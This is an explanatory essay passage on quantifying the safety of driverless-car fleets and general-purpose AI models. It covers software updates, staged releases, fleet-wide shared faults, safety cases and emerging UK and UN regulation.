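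Counting updates instead of miles is one way to quantify this uncertainty. Suppose a company has released 50 updates and none made its cars much more dangerous. By the rule of three, up to 6% of its updates could still do so. If such an update multiplied the injury rate by ten and the rest left it unchanged, the expected rate after the next release could be as high as 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 10, or 1.54 times the old one. Driving another 100 million miles on the current version would not lower that figure.

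Regression tests restore some of the lost evidence. Engineers run the new version through scenarios that earlier versions handled well and look for any that it handles worse. Where both versions do the same thing, experience with the old one still counts. But identical behavior in 99.9% of scenarios doesn't mean that 99.9% of the evidence still applies, because the crashes may all be in the other 0.1%. The tests also cover only situations somebody thought to include. A 2025 release led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, and regression tests would have caught this only if they included a scenario in which a car waits for a school bus.

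Companies can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first. The table shows what would happen if a fleet tried a new version on 5% of its cars for two weeks. The fleet drives 4 million miles a week and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles.

| True effect of the update | Expected injury crashes in the trial | Chance of at least one | Expected crashes if every car had the update |
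|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.27 | 24% | 5.4 |
| Rate doubles | 0.54 | 41% | 11 |
| Rate rises tenfold | 2.7 | 93% | 54 |

The trial would probably reveal a tenfold increase, with two or three crashes instead of 54. It could not distinguish a doubling from no change, so staged release protects people from very bad updates but doesn't show that an update is good.

Waymo's long-run record suggests that its updates have mostly not undone its safety advantage. Its researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over the first 7.1 million driverless miles. The figure is now 82%, although the method of calculating the benchmark has changed since. Waymo pools all software versions in this comparison because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. It points out that recent driving dominates the total. In the four areas that Jang studied, about 35% of all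 driverless miles to June 2026 came in the last six months of that period.

A pooled crash rate can still hide a temporary increase. Jang found only three version labels in the public crash reports, and one label covered about 99% of the crashes, so outsiders can't easily look for such an increase. A release that raised the crash rate for six weeks would most likely carry the same label as the releases before and after it.

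### Faults that a whole fleet shares

Ordinary motor insurance works partly because thousands of drivers rarely crash at once. But in a driverless fleet, a software fault or an outside event, such as the San Francisco power failure, can affect every car on the same day.

Suppose a fleet causes an average of one death a year in unrelated crashes, and each year there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a bad update or a hijacked control system kills 200 people. This risk raises the average only from 1 to 1.2 deaths a year, and there is a 99% chance that a ten-year record will contain no such event. An analyst who fitted the Poisson model to a record without one would conclude that more than five deaths in a year should happen about once in 1,700 years, and that 200 deaths would practically never happen. If the disaster did happen, an insurer that had kept enough money for five deaths would face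 a bill forty times as large.

The average number of crashes doesn't show whether cars tend to fail together. If each of N cars has a small chance p of crashing on a given day, the expected number of crashes is Np whether they fail independently or all at once. But the standard deviation is about √(Np) in the first case and about N√p in the second. For 3,000 cars, the second standard deviation is about 55 times the first.

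Nuclear engineers have a simple correction for shared causes of failure. If two backup pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. If 5% of failures have a cause that disables both pumps, they will fail together about once in 20,000 demands, or 50 times as often. An assessor could apply the same correction to a fleet of cars, but a short record seldom contains enough shared failures to estimate what percentage of failures are shared. The assessor has to estimate that percentage by studying what the cars have in common, such as maps, software, phone networks and remote assistants.

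When a harm has never occurred, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on its rate, but the bound is very weak for fleet-wide disasters. Exposure to such disasters is better measured in years of operation than in miles, because another thousand cars running the same software would make a disaster larger but would not add a thousand independent tests. A company that has gone six years without a fleet-wide disaster can rule out only rates above one every two years, however many miles its cars have driven.

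### The dispute over mechanism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both met their specifications. Leveson, like Khlaaf, considers probabilities of software failure misleading. Analysts using her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), start from the losses people want to prevent and work out which control actions could cause them, such as braking too late.

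The Uber crash in Tempe fits Leveson's account well. A review of Uber's decisions about braking and its reliance on the operator could have found the danger, but the record of earlier incidents pointed to a different danger.

The claim about probabilities is only partly right. A software fault stays the same, but the situations that trigger it arrive irregularly, so it still causes failures at some frequency in a given setting. The school bus fault was the same in every affected Waymo car, yet it led to only about one citation per 1.4 million miles. That rate depends on how often the cars meet school buses, so it is a mistake to treat it as a property of the software, like a valve's failure rate, and apply it in a town with ten times as many school buses.

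Khlaaf also argues that stricter development methods, the usual remedy for ordinary software, don't transfer to AI. These methods depend on careful design leading to predictable behaviour, but the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns. This seems correct, and it weakens the mechanism-based case at least as much as the outcome-based one, because engineers can follow every recommended step and still not know what the model will do.

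Defenders of outcome-based assessment reply that mechanism-based methods have not predicted harm in the field any better. No published study seems to have tested this by having both kinds of assessor forecast the same fleet's injuries. Some evidence supports the defenders, such as the disagreement between experts using ISO 26262. But a forecast is a poor test of a method whose main purpose is prevention. If a hazard analysis reveals a fault and engineers remove it, the injuries that fault would have caused never appear in any record, so a test of forecasts would not count their prevention.

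Arguments about common harms can be checked against outcomes, but arguments about rare ones often can't, though the defenders also say that outcomes check every other argument. If a company predicts fewer than one injury crash per million miles, ten million miles of driving will show whether it was badly wrong. But suppose a company estimates that a fleet-wide disaster will happen once in 1,000 years, and the true rate is once in 50. There would still be an 89% chance of six years without a disaster, so the company's record over that time probably wouldn't reveal the error.

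### Safety cases and release criteria

A safety case can use each kind of evidence where it is stronger. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) divides a safety case's acceptance criteria, the limits on risk that the system must meet, into two types. Global criteria apply to overall statistics, such as injuries per million miles, while scenario-based criteria apply to particular situations, such as meeting a stopped school bus. A fleet needs both because it can have a very low injury rate and still pass school buses illegally.

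Waymo tests every new software version against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle, its driving and the way the company runs the service. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) explains that Waymo treats these criteria as predictions, which are compared with crash data after deployment. Waymo says that good results build confidence in the process for deciding what is safe enough, but that the comparison isn't meant to settle that question itself.

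This is a reasonable answer to the objection about new places and new software, because the company relies on its release process, which stays much the same when the city or the version changes. But the evidence for that process is weaker than the 271 million miles suggest. If each new city counts as one trial, five successful launches rule out only failure rates above 45%. Outsiders can check only part of the argument, since Waymo publishes its crash data but not the full test results behind each release.

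UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no maximum crash rate. It asks companies to monitor indicators tied to particular claims in the safety case. For example, if a company claims that its car detects pedestrians at night in time to stop, it tracks how often the car detects them late. Too many late detections would disprove the claim, possibly before the car hits anyone. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led the original drafting of the standard, argues that a lower average crash rate isn't enough if the remaining risk shifts towards a vulnerable group such as pedestrians.

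British ministers have decided against a numerical target for now. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on draft safety principles, the government argues that early deployments will be too small to show whether a fleet has met such a target, and that crash figures arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. It proposes to judge whether a vehicle behaves like a "careful and competent" human driver, for example by anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. Ministers must also report each year on how authorised vehicles perform. The consultation ran until September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the final statement is due to go to Parliament in 2027.

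Judging behaviour avoids the wait for crash data, but a system that behaves well in one place may not do so in another. A 40-minute driving test works for people because they have similar eyes and brains, so someone who copes with one busy junction will probably cope with the next. An examiner can't assume this about a neural network, so the annual reports will have to test the government's belief that careful behaviour leads to fewer injuries.

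Under the tenth draft principle, any comparison with human drivers should use comparable places and circumstances, and should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The first requirement would stop a company from using Phoenix crash rates to justify a service in Leeds. The second is hard to meet with crash data because there are no mileage figures for such drivers, so companies would probably have to use a driver model such as Waymo's NIEON.

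Earlier rules were less consistent in tying risk criteria to the setting. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that a 2022 EU regulation ties its risk criteria to the operational design domain, while UN Regulation 157 uses human driving as the baseline without tying its criteria to that domain.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management, show that their test methods are credible and monitor performance after deployment. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that the draft required a safety case and reports of serious occurrences. A manufacturer's safety argument for a new car in a new country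 is partly a forecast, so regulators need the monitoring to find out if it was wrong.

### General-purpose AI

Risk estimates are hardest to transfer for general-purpose AI models, because people use the same model in thousands of settings and its makers replace it every few months. Khlaaf proposes assessing each use separately, much as aviation authorities certify each aircraft design.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace to try to estimate risks that have no record. Assessors list a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, then trace how each could lead to harm. The assessors write down their assumptions and place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as one order of magnitude each. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the traditional method of combining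 component failure rates won't work, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in new ways.

Broad bands reflect uncertainty better than precise guesses, but they can cover very different levels of risk. If a disaster has a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people, the expected toll is between 0.1 and 10 deaths a year. A company could halve the risk without changing either band. The method is probably more useful for exposing assumptions and finding overlooked ways harm could happen than for deciding which of two models is safer.

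*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that black-box assessment, which tests only a model's outputs, misses risks. It says that assessing the most capable models may require access to their training data or inner workings. It also warns that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. False confidence is a more serious problem for AI models than for driverless taxis, because a taxi company that underestimates ordinary crashes will soon see the error in its injury rate, whereas a false claim about a rare catastrophe could go uncorrected until the catastrophe happens.

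For more common harms, such as bad medical advice, counting incidents could work much as it does for cars. The main obstacle is missing data on how much people use the systems. A hundred reports of harmful medical advice could come from a thousand conversations or a billion. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies disclose little about where and how people use their models, and that incident databases are voluntary and hard to combine.
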